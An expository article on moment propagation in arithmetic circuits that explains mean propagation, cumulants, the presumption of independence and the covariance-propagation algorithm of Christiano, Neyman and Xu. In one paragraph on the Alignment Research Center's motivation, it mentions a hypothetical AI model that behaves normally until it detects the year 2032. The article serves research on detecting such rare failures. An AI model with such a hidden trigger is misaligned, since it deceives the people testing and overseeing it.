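# Moment propagation through multiplication gates in arithmetic circuits

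## Arithmetic circuits and the problem of estimating their average output

An arithmetic circuit computes a number from other numbers using only addition and multiplication. If the inputs are random, so is the output, and moment propagation is a family of methods for estimating the output's average from the circuit's description alone. These methods work through the circuit one operation at a time, as if running it, but carry a few summary statistics from step to step instead of actual values. The version that takes the least computation carries only means, while more compute-intensive versions add covariances and their higher-order analogues. Additions are easy to handle, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the multiplications.

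*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the version described here. It was written at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, and the centre's later work builds on it.

### The circuit and the task

A circuit is a list of wires $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_m$, each holding one value. There are four kinds of wire:

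- an input wire, equal to one of the inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$;
- a constant wire, equal to a fixed real number;
- a sum gate, equal to the sum of two earlier wires;
- a product gate, equal to the product of two earlier wires.

The two earlier wires may be the same one, so a product gate can square a wire. Subtraction needs no gate of its own, since one can multiply by the constant $-1$ and add. To evaluate the circuit, go down the list in order; the last wire is the output, $C(z_1,\dots,z_n)$. Here is a small example:

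$$x_1=z_1,\quad x_2=z_2,\quad x_3=1,\quad x_4=x_1+x_2,\quad x_5=x_2+x_3,\quad x_6=x_4x_5.$$

With $z_1=1$ and $z_2=2$ the wires take the values 1, 2, 1, 3, 3 and 9. The circuit computes $(z_1+z_2)(z_2+1)$.

Every wire is a polynomial in the inputs, and the gates determine an upper bound on its degree, called the formal degree. Inputs have formal degree one and constants zero, a product gate adds the formal degrees of its factors, and a sum gate takes the larger of the two. The true degree can be lower because terms may cancel. Formal degree can grow very fast. For example, ten product gates in a row, each squaring the wire before it, turn $z$ into $z^{1024}$.

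The task is to estimate $\mathbb{E}[C]$, the expected output when the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In principle, one can compute it exactly by expanding the output into monomials and replacing each power of an input with its known average, which is zero for odd powers and $1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2k-1)$ for $z^{2k}$. But even a small circuit can expand into too many monomials to enumerate in practice.

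No cleverer exact method is likely to work for every circuit. Take any $n\times n$ table of numbers $a_{ij}$ and consider the circuit that computes

$$z_1z_2\cdots z_n\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{i1}z_1+\dots+a_{in}z_n\right).$$

It needs a number of gates roughly proportional to $n^2$. Only monomials with even powers survive the averaging, so each $z_j$ must appear at least once among the $n$ brackets. Since there are only $n$ brackets, each $z_j$ appears exactly once. This leaves the sum, over every way of picking one entry from each row and each column, of the product of those entries. That sum is the permanent of the table, which Christiano and colleagues note is very difficult to compute or even approximate. So for general circuits one has to settle for an estimate.

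### Why not just sample?

The obvious way to estimate a circuit's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the circuit on random inputs and averages the outputs. With $N$ samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$, regardless of the circuit's structure. Sampling is therefore a very good default, and any other method should be compared against it.

Sampling is inefficient when the average depends on rare inputs. For example, five product gates are enough to compute $z^{20}$, whose mean is exactly 654,729,075. Most of that mean comes from values of $z$ around $\pm 4.5$, but $|z|$ exceeds 4.5 in only about seven draws per million. The variance is about 750,000 times the square of the mean, so a typical relative error of 10% requires about 75 million samples. A method that uses the circuit's structure can compute the mean with a one-line formula.

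The Alignment Research Center cares about this problem because of rare failures in AI systems. Its paper *Competing with sampling* gives a stylised example. Suppose a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total. Rarity in testing is also little reassurance, because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

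The other motive is explanation, since a sample average can show that an output is usually large but not why. Christiano and colleagues call estimating from samples inductive reasoning, and contrast it with deductive estimates, which work forward from the circuit's definition to its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now mostly uses the word "mechanistic" for the deductive kind. It has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers the working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

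This rule can produce estimates that look odd. Suppose a function takes $n$ bits as input, the default estimate of its average is zero, and it returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone checks. Sampling would put the average at 1. According to the Alignment Research Center, a mechanistic estimator given no other information about the function should answer $100/2^n$, because a hundred terms of the sum are known and no structural information bears on the rest. That estimate is far too low if the function always returns 1. The centre is betting that such a function has a short structural reason for always returning 1, and that an estimator given that reason would get the average right.

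The long-run hope is to apply this to trained neural networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes training a network against a mechanistic estimate of its errors, so that a dangerous event could influence training even if it never appeared in a sample. So far the centre has beaten sampling only for wide networks with random weights. Arithmetic circuits are much simpler, and they are useful to study because they have so few rules.

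### The presumption of independence

To make deductive estimates when an exact calculation is out of reach, Christiano and colleagues rely on the presumption of independence. If they know nothing about how two quantities are related, they guess that the quantities are unrelated and revise the guess if they find a connection. For an expected product, this means estimating $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$.

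Number theorists often reason this way. The standard example is counting twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number $x$ up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. The probability that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is very hard to calculate. If we presume that the two events are independent, the probability is about $1/\ln^2 N$, and there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin prime pairs up to $N$.

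This estimate needs correcting. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, but possible divisibility by 3, 5 and the other odd primes lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to $1.32\,N/\ln^2 N$, which appears to match the counts. Proof is much harder. In September 2026, the best proven result was only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other. Weijie Su of OpenAI had just reached that figure with the help of AI, as 韩 (2026) reported in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*.

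The uncorrected argument can also fail completely. Applied to $x$ and $x+1$, it predicts $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of consecutive primes, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive integers is even. An estimate of this kind can therefore be wrong by chance or because of a connection that nobody has noticed yet, and the probabilities in the argument cover only chance.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. This efficient program takes a formal description of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It always returns a number, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments come in, whereas a proof checker returns no verdict until it receives a valid proof. For a circuit, the quantity is the expected output, and an argument might be an observation that two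 particular wires are correlated.

The three authors list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimates should add up the way expectations do, and it should return constants unchanged. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer even if the arguments are reordered or repeated. It should also presume independence where it has no reason not to. The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

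### Means, covariances and cumulants

To use the presumption of independence inside a circuit, one needs a precise way of writing down how wires are related. The familiar statistics go part of the way. The mean $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the long-run average of $X$. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance of two variables,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

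is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high as the other is low; the covariance of a variable with itself is its variance. Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Independent variables have covariance zero, but the converse fails.

It fails quickly in circuits. Let $w=z_1z_2$ be the product of two inputs. The pairwise covariances of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $w$ are all zero, but they don't capture the dependence among the three variables, any two of which determine the third when none is zero.

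Joint cumulants extend the list of statistics to relations among three or more variables. The joint cumulant $\kappa(X_1,\dots,X_r)$ is the part of the expected product $\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_r]$ that smaller groups of the variables do not account for, and $r$ is its order. The definition is the partition formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2\cdots X_r]=\sum_{\pi}\;\prod_{B\in\pi}\kappa(X_i : i\in B).$$

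The sum runs over every way $\pi$ of dividing the $r$ variables into groups, and each group $B$ contributes its own cumulant. One of the divisions puts all the variables into a single group, so the formula fixes the order-$r$ cumulant once all the lower ones are known. For one variable there is only one division, and $\kappa(X)=\mathbb{E}[X]$. For two variables there are two, and

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y)+\kappa(X,Y),$$

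so that $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance. Three variables have five divisions, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ]=\kappa(X,Y,Z)+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)+\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)+\mathbb{E}[Z]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathbb{E}[Z].$$

Every term on the right except the first contains a mean. The means of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $w$ are all zero, so $\kappa(z_1,z_2,w)$ equals the expected product, $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2z_2^2]=1$. This third-order cumulant reflects the relation among the three variables that their covariances do not show.

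There is an equivalent definition that makes some facts easier to see. Attach a parameter $t_i$ to each variable and expand

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t_1X_1+\dots+t_rX_r}\right]$$

in powers of the parameters; the coefficient of $t_1t_2\cdots t_r$ is $\kappa(X_1,\dots,X_r)$. (For a wire such as $z^3$ this expectation is infinite, and one has to treat the expansion as a purely formal series. The partition formula has no such problem, as every wire has finite averages of all its powers.) If some of the variables are independent of all the others, the expectation factors and its logarithm splits into two separate sums, so any cumulant that mixes the two groups is zero. And if the variables are jointly Gaussian, the logarithm is

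$$\sum_i t_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}t_it_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j),$$

with no terms beyond the quadratic ones. All cumulants of a Gaussian above order two therefore vanish.

This suggests how to generalise the presumption of independence. Guessing $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ for an expected product is the same as guessing that $\kappa(X,Y)=0$. Christiano and colleagues propose extending this default to every order, taking any unknown joint cumulant to be zero until there is a reason to think otherwise. They claim only that this guess is better than nothing and not obviously easy to improve on.

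### Why sums are easy

Cumulants are linear in each argument. For any variables,

$$\kappa(X+Y,\,W_2,\dots,W_r)=\kappa(X,\,W_2,\dots,W_r)+\kappa(Y,\,W_2,\dots,W_r),$$

and a constant multiplier comes straight out in front. To see why, solve the partition formula for the top cumulant. It equals an expected product minus various products of lower-order cumulants, and $X+Y$ appears exactly once in each term. Expectations are linear, so order one is fine, and each order then follows from the ones below it.

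At a sum gate, then, an algorithm can get every cumulant of the new wire by adding up cumulants of the same order that it already has. In the example circuit, $x_4=z_1+z_2$ and $x_5=z_2+1$, so

$$\kappa(x_4,x_5)=\kappa(z_1,z_2)+\kappa(z_1,1)+\kappa(z_2,z_2)+\kappa(z_2,1)=0+0+1+0=1.$$

The terms with a constant drop out because a constant has no cumulants except its mean. If a new wire appears in a cumulant more than once, one expands each appearance in turn. For example, the variance of $X+Y$ is $\kappa(X,X)+2\kappa(X,Y)+\kappa(Y,Y)$. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property at the matrix multiplications of a neural network, where every new value is a weighted sum of old ones.

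The rule is exact at every order, so an addition gate passes on any errors in the cumulants of its two summands but adds no new ones. Multiplying by a constant wire also adds no error, although it formally uses a product gate.

That leaves the product gates where both factors vary. The inputs are independent Gaussians whose only non-zero cumulants are their variances. Sum gates alone cannot produce a non-zero cumulant above order two, but a single product gate can, as $w=z_1z_2$ showed. Products also require cumulants of higher order than the quantity being computed. The mean of a product depends on the covariance of its factors, and the covariance of a product with another wire depends on a third-order cumulant. An algorithm that stops at any fixed order will eventually need a cumulant it has not kept, and will have to guess it.

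## The mean of a product and the covariance it depends on

The definition of covariance, rearranged, already gives the mean of a product gate:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

To see where the second term comes from, split each factor into its mean and its deviation from the mean, $X=\mu_X+\tilde X$ and $Y=\mu_Y+\tilde Y$, and multiply out:

$$XY=\mu_X\mu_Y+\mu_X\tilde Y+\mu_Y\tilde X+\tilde X\tilde Y.$$

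Deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish in expectation. The expectation of the last term is the covariance, which need not be zero because two deviations that tend to share a sign have a positive product on average.

The identity is exact for any two variables with finite second moments, meaning that $X^2$ and $Y^2$ have finite averages. Neither variable has to be Gaussian. Every wire in these circuits has a finite second moment.

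Engineers often meet the same formula as an approximation. TU Delft's *Mean and variance propagation laws*, a textbook chapter, estimates the mean of a function of random variables from the first terms of its Taylor series. For the product of two variables, the series ends at the second order, so the estimate is exact. The chapter calls its formula the "mean propagation law", which can be confusing because the method that Christiano, Neyman and Xu call mean propagation omits the covariance.

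### Mean propagation

Mean propagation carries one estimated mean $\hat\mu$ per wire. A constant wire gets its own value and an input wire gets 0. A sum gate adds the estimates of its two summands, and a product gate multiplies those of its two factors:

$$\hat\mu_{XY}=\hat\mu_X\,\hat\mu_Y.$$

This is the exact identity without its last term. If the estimates for both factors are right, the error at the gate (the true mean minus the estimate) is $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$.

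The procedure amounts to running the circuit once with every input set to its mean. For standard normal inputs, it returns $C(0,\dots,0)$, the constant term of the output polynomial. Christiano and colleagues expect this estimate to beat always guessing zero in typical cases, but they say it is hard even to formalize that claim so that it could be proved.

Their example is the circuit from the previous section, $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so mean propagation gives $0\times1=0$. The true mean comes from expanding the product:

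$$(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)=z_1+z_2+z_1z_2+z_2^2.$$

The first three terms average to 0 and the last to 1, so the true mean is 1. The missing 1 is the covariance already computed for these two factors, which equals the variance of $z_2$, the only input they share. If the second factor used a fresh input instead, the circuit would be $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_3)$, whose mean is 0. Mean propagation returns 0 for both circuits because its rule does not depend on which inputs the factors share.

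When the factors are linear in the inputs, with $X=a_0+\sum_i a_iz_i$ and $Y=b_0+\sum_i b_iz_i$, the correction is $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\sum_i a_ib_i$. Each shared input contributes the product of its two coefficients, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

Mean propagation fails on even a single squaring gate. If $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate for $z\cdot z$ is $0\times0=0$, but the mean of $z^2$ is 1. Both factors are the same wire, so their covariance is the wire's variance, and mean propagation leaves it out. For the square of the sum of a hundred uncorrelated inputs like $z$, the true mean is 100 and the estimate is still 0.

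### How large the error at one gate can be

The covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances):

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)|\le\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To prove it, we rescale the deviations to $U=\tilde X/\sigma_X$ and $V=\tilde Y/\sigma_Y$, which both have variance 1, and write $\rho=\mathbb{E}[UV]$ for their correlation. The average of $(U-V)^2$ is $2-2\rho$ and the average of $(U+V)^2$ is $2+2\rho$. Neither can be negative, so $\rho$ lies between $-1$ and $1$.

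Equality requires $U=V$ or $U=-V$, so the error reaches the bound when one factor is a linear function of the other, $Y=kX+l$, as Hössjer and Sjölander (2021) also note in *Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables*. For example, the error and the bound are both 1 for the gate $z\cdot z$. In $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, the factors have standard deviations $\sqrt2$ and 1, so the bound is about 1.41, while the error is 1.

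The bound is of limited use because mean propagation doesn't compute the standard deviations it requires. For wires of high degree, the bound can also be enormous even when there is no error. For example, the factors of $z_1^8\cdot z_2^8$ are independent, so multiplying their means gives the correct answer, $105^2=11{,}025$. But each factor has a variance of 2,016,000, so the bound allows an error about 180 times as large as the answer.

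### When the dependence is unknown

Someone who doesn't know the covariance, and would rather not guess it, can report an interval instead. Gray, Ferson and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution-free risk analysis*, collect rules for doing this without assuming anything about how the variables depend on each other. Their rule for the mean of a product is

$$\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\pm\sigma_X\sigma_Y.$$

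If the factors have means 10 and 25 and variances 1 and 5, the mean of their product lies between 247.8 and 252.2. A wrong guess about their dependence would hardly matter, because the standard deviations are small relative to the means. The dependence often matters much more in circuits with mean-zero inputs. For two standard normal factors, the rule gives the interval from $-1$ to $1$, so even the sign of the mean is undetermined.

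Knowing that the correlation is not negative removes the lower half of the interval. Knowing the two distributions can also narrow it, since some pairs of distributions cannot be perfectly correlated. In an example from Gray and colleagues, $A$ and $B$ are normal with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, and the correlation between $e^{A}$ and $e^{B}$ cannot exceed about 0.8, however they are coupled. In general, the mean of a two-factor product is largest when high values of one factor go with high values of the other, and smallest when they go with low ones.

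Knowing the ranges of the variables also helps bound the mean of their product. For two variables between 0 and 1 with means $p$ and $q$, the sharp bounds of Hössjer and Sjölander are $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$. Suppose that two events each have probability 0.01. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.0001, but without that assumption it could be anything from 0 to 0.01. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of a hundred, or by much more if the events are rarer. These bounds suit circuits that compute with bits. They are useless for Gaussian inputs, because every wire that isn't constant then has an infinite range.

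Gray and colleagues are much more suspicious of assuming independence than Christiano and his co-authors. They call the assumption "very widely abused in risk analysis" and cite analyses that treat body weight and skin surface area as independent. Unlike a default guess, their intervals are guaranteed to contain the true mean if the starting information is right.

Guaranteed bounds on the mean can be wide, as a calculation by Gray and colleagues for a cube shows. Let $X$ have mean 3, a variance between 1 and 3, and values between 1 and 5. A formula for powers of positive variables puts the mean of $X^3$ between 33.8 and 55.8. Mean propagation would give $3^3=27$, which is impossible. If the range starts at $-1$ instead of 1, that formula no longer applies, and one has to multiply $X^2$ by $X$ with the general rule. This rule allows for any dependence between the two factors, even though $X$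 determines $X^2$ exactly, and the interval grows to between 7.4 and 58. Gray and colleagues consider this still informative, and for a short formula it may be. But two multiplications were enough to widen the interval this much, and a circuit can have thousands. A default guess for the covariance comes without a guarantee, but it still gives a usable number at the end of a long circuit.

### Dependence without covariance

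Mean propagation needs less than independence to be right at a gate. It only needs the covariance to be zero, and strongly dependent wires can satisfy that. The standard case is $z$ and $z^2$. The first determines the second completely, yet

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,z^2)=\mathbb{E}[z^3]-\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]=0-0\cdot1=0.$$

Large values of $z^2$ occur equally often with very positive and very negative values of $z$, so their contributions to the covariance cancel. The mean of $z\cdot z^2$ is therefore the product of the means.

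The dependence between $z$ and $z^2$ matters again at the next gate. The products $z\cdot z^2$ and $z\cdot u^2$, where $u$ is a separate input, both have mean 0. Multiplying each by $z$ gives products with means $\mathbb{E}[z^4]=3$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^2]\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]=1$. An algorithm that treated $z$ and $z^2$ as independent because their covariance is zero would compute the correct mean at the first gate but the wrong one at the second.

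With three factors, the mean of the product can differ from the product of the means even when every pair has zero covariance, as in the earlier example of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1z_2$. In *Coskewness under dependence uncertainty*, Bernard, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how large or small the mean of a product can be when each factor's distribution is known but the dependence between them is not. They knew of no complete solution for three or more factors, but for distributions symmetric around zero they found the exact extremes and a coupling that attains them.

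The following construction maximizes the mean of the product of three standard normal variables. All three factors have the absolute value of a single standard normal variable $z$. Separate fair coin flips set the signs of the first two factors, and the third factor is positive if those signs agree and negative if they differ. Each factor is then standard normal, and each pair has covariance zero. But the product of the three signs is always positive, so the mean of the product is $\mathbb{E}|z|^3\approx1.60$. Reversing the third sign gives $-1.60$. The two cases have the same means and pairwise covariances, so no method that uses only those numbers can distinguish them.

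### Errors along a chain of products

An error at one gate passes into every later gate that uses the result. Consider a chain that multiplies $X_1$ by $X_2$, the result by $X_3$, and so on. Write $P_k=X_1\cdots X_k$ for the partial product and $e_k$ for the error in its estimated mean. If the means $\mu_k$ of the individual factors are known exactly, subtracting the mean-propagation rule from the exact identity gives

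$$e_k=\mu_k\,e_{k-1}+\mathrm{Cov}(P_{k-1},X_k).$$

The old error gets multiplied by the mean of the new factor, and the gate adds a new error of its own. For three factors this becomes

$$e_3=\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,\mu_3+\mathrm{Cov}(X_1X_2,X_3).$$

Over a longer chain, the covariance missed at gate $k$ reaches the output multiplied by $\mu_{k+1}\mu_{k+2}\cdots\mu_n$.

The means of later factors therefore determine how much an early error matters. For example, mean propagation is off by 1 on $z\cdot z$. If the result is then multiplied by ten factors $2+u_1,\dots,2+u_{10}$, each with a fresh input, the later gates add no new error because each factor is independent of everything before it. But each gate doubles the existing error, so the final mean is 1,024 while the estimate is 0. If the later factors had mean one half, the error would shrink to about 0.001, and a single independent factor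 with mean zero would remove it.

The growth in the error matters less when the first estimate is not zero. Independent later factors multiply the estimate and the error by the same amount, so the relative error does not change. If the chain starts with $(3+z)^2$, whose mean is 10 and whose estimate is 9, the final estimate is 10% too low however many independent factors follow.

The error is larger when the estimated means of both factors are already wrong. Squaring $z$ three times gives $z^2$, $z^4$ and $z^8$, with true means 1, 3 and 105, but mean propagation returns 0 each time. At the last gate, correcting the estimate for $z^4$ from 0 to 3 would raise the estimate for $z^8$ only to 9. The remaining 96 is the variance of $z^4$, which the factors' means do not determine, even when they are exact.

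Other kinds of circuit have the same problem. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) studies circuits that combine uncertain probabilities. Treating dependent nodes as independent produced errors that grew as the calculation went on, and the remedy was to carry a covariance matrix along with the means. Of the algorithms that Wu and colleagues use for random neural networks, even the one that needs the least computation tracks the sum of the variances in each layer as well as the means, which adds one number per layer. A general arithmetic circuit can multiply any two of its wires, so correcting every product requires the covariance of the two wires being multiplied. The algorithm has to compute these covariances gate by gate too.

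## Updating covariances at a product gate

A later gate might multiply any two wires, so the algorithm must compute the covariance of each new wire with every earlier wire. It must also compute the new wire's variance, in case a later gate squares it. At a sum gate, these follow from covariances it has already computed. At a product gate, they also depend on third- and fourth-order cumulants.

### The exact rules

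Let $X$ and $Y$ be the factors of a product gate and $W$ any earlier wire. With tildes for deviations from the mean, as before, the product deviates from its own mean by

$$XY-\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\tilde X+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\tilde Y+\tilde X\tilde Y-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Multiplying by $\tilde W$ and averaging gives the covariance with $W$. The last term on the right is a constant, so it drops out, leaving

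$$\mathrm{Cov}(XY,W)=\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,W)+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)+\kappa(X,Y,W).$$

The third-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y,W)$ is the average of $\tilde X\tilde Y\tilde W$, and sometimes it is the whole covariance. For example, suppose two separate gates both compute $z_1z_2$, and let $W$ be the output of the earlier one. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ have mean zero, the first two terms vanish and the covariance is $\kappa(z_1,z_2,z_1z_2)$, which equals 1, as shown earlier.

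For the variance, square the deviation instead and average:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(XY)={}&\mathbb{E}[X]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathbb{E}[Y]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\\&+\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2\\&+2\,\mathbb{E}[X]\,\kappa(X,Y,Y)+2\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\kappa(X,X,Y)+\kappa(X,X,Y,Y).\end{aligned}$$

The top two lines need only means, variances and the covariance of the factors. The bottom line contains the third- and fourth-order terms.

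Leo Goodman published the exact variance of a product in *On the Exact Variance of Products* (1960). Bohrnstedt and Goldberger extended it to the covariance of two products, $XY$ and $UV$, in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (1969). Setting $U$ to the constant 1 in their formula gives the covariance rule above. They also pointed out that Goodman's formula holds for factors with mean zero, although his derivation assumed non-zero means. This case matters for circuits because all their inputs have mean zero.

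Goodman compared his formula with the usual approximation, which keeps only the top line. For independent factors, the approximation is too low by $\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. This hardly matters if both factors have mean 10 and variance 1, since the approximation gives 200 and the true variance is 201. But for $z_1z_2$, the approximation gives 0 and the true variance is 1.

Longer products require higher-order averages. *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products* (Goodman, 1961) derives the variance of a product of three dependent factors, which involves averages of products of up to six deviations. A circuit multiplies only two wires at a time, so it never needs that formula directly. But one of those wires may itself carry a product, and then a third-order cumulant such as $\kappa(XY,Z,Z)$ depends on higher-order averages of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$.

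### The joint-normal assumption

Covariance propagation carries an estimated mean for every wire and an estimated covariance for every pair, so it has no values for the third- and fourth-order terms. The joint-normal assumption sets them to zero. The covariance rule becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(XY,W)\approx\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,W)+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W),$$

and the variance rule loses its bottom line. Both are exact if $X$, $Y$ and $W$ really are jointly Gaussian. However, the product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian unless one of them is constant, so the assumption usually stops being true after the first product gate.

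Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for assuming joint normality anyway. First, the Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance matrix. Entropy measures how uncertain the variables are, so choosing the Gaussian adds as little information as possible to the covariances. Second, if the wires are not jointly normal, it is not at all clear which way the deviation would push the estimate.

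Neither argument is conclusive. The entropy argument applies when only the means and covariances are known, but the algorithm also has the circuit, which determines every cumulant. The argument about direction is stronger for covariances than for variances. Replacing $W$ by $-W$ reverses the sign of $\kappa(X,Y,W)$, so without information about $W$ there is no reason to expect either sign. But changing the sign of $X$ or $Y$ does not affect $\kappa(X,X,Y,Y)$. This cumulant can be arbitrarily large, but it cannot fall below $-\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2$, because the variance of $\tilde X\tilde Y$ would then be negative.

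The same rules appear in work on neural networks whose weights are random variables, where multiplying a weight by a neuron's output gives a product of two random factors. Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri (2020), in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat each such product as a Gaussian with the mean, variance and covariances given by these rules. They admit that this is a crude approximation for a single product. They also show that a sum of several independent products quickly comes to look Gaussian, but an arithmetic circuit need not contain such sums.

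### The full algorithm

Write $\hat\mu_k$ for the estimated mean of wire $x_k$ and $s_{jk}$ for the estimated covariance of $x_j$ and $x_k$, so that $s_{kk}$ is the estimated variance of $x_k$. The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues goes down the list of wires and, at each one, fills in its mean, its variance and its covariance with every earlier wire $x_j$:

- **Constant $c$:** $\hat\mu_k=c$, and every covariance is zero, including $s_{kk}$.
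- **Input:** $\hat\mu_k=0$, $s_{kk}=1$, and $s_{jk}=0$ for every earlier wire.
- **Sum, $x_k=x_a+x_b$:** $\hat\mu_k=\hat\mu_a+\hat\mu_b$, $\;s_{jk}=s_{ja}+s_{jb}$, and $s_{kk}=s_{aa}+2s_{ab}+s_{bb}$.
- **Product, $x_k=x_ax_b$:**

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\mu_k&=\hat\mu_a\hat\mu_b+s_{ab},\\ s_{jk}&=\hat\mu_b\,s_{ja}+\hat\mu_a\,s_{jb},\\ s_{kk}&=\hat\mu_a^2s_{bb}+\hat\mu_b^2s_{aa}+2\hat\mu_a\hat\mu_bs_{ab}+s_{aa}s_{bb}+s_{ab}^2.\end{aligned}$$

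The estimated mean of the last wire is the answer. The product rules also cover squaring, where $a=b$. For $z\cdot z$, they correctly give a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

A circuit with $m$ wires has $m(m+1)/2$ variances and covariances, and each takes a few operations to compute, so the running time grows as $m^2$. A thousand wires have about 500,000 of these entries, and a million wires have about 500 billion. Running the circuit once takes about $m$ operations, so roughly $m$ samples could be drawn in the same time. Tracking only some pairs is faster but can lead to impossible estimates.

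Christiano and colleagues tried the algorithm on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and found its estimates "often much more reasonable" than those of mean propagation. They report no figures, and say the claim is hard to justify formally because it is easy to construct circuits where the algorithm does worse than nothing.

One such circuit computes $z^4$ twice, once as $((z\cdot z)\cdot z)\cdot z$ and once by squaring $z\cdot z$, then subtracts the second result from the first. In the first calculation, the estimated means of $z^2$, $z^3$ and $z^4$ are 1, 0 and 1. In the second, the estimated mean of $z^4$ is $1^2+2=3$, which is correct. The output is always 0, but the algorithm estimates its mean as $1-3=-2$, while mean propagation correctly estimates 0.

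A theorem about typical circuits requires choosing a distribution over circuits. Christiano and colleagues doubted that such a result would carry over to realistic circuits. Wu and colleagues have since proved one for wide random neural networks with polynomial activation functions. At a fixed depth, the mean squared error of a version of covariance propagation falls as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the width. The calculation takes about as much computation as $n$ samples, which would give a mean squared error of order $1/n$.

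### A linear function plus noise

Covariance propagation is also an exact calculation for a simpler circuit. Replace the output of each product gate by

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]+\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\tilde X+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\tilde Y+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise. It has mean zero and variance $\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2$, and it is independent of every earlier wire. The covariance of this expression with $W$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,W)+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)$, since the noise contributes nothing. Its variance is the top line of the exact formula, from the linear part, plus the second line, from the noise. These are the algorithm's rules.

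The noise replaces $\tilde X\tilde Y-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, the part of the product that the linear terms leave out. If the wires are jointly normal, that part has exactly the variance above and is uncorrelated with every earlier wire. Unlike the noise, however, it is not independent of the factors, which determine it completely. At the gate $z_1z_2$, both means are zero, so the linear terms vanish and noise with variance 1 replaces the whole product.

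Engineers who track moving systems use a general form of this idea, called statistical linearization. *On the Relationship Between Iterated Statistical Linearization and Quasi-Newton Methods* (2023) describes it as replacing a nonlinear function with the sum of a linear function, a constant and Gaussian noise, all chosen to suit the distribution of the inputs. Ordinary linearization omits the noise, which for a product gives the approximate variance that Goodman criticised.

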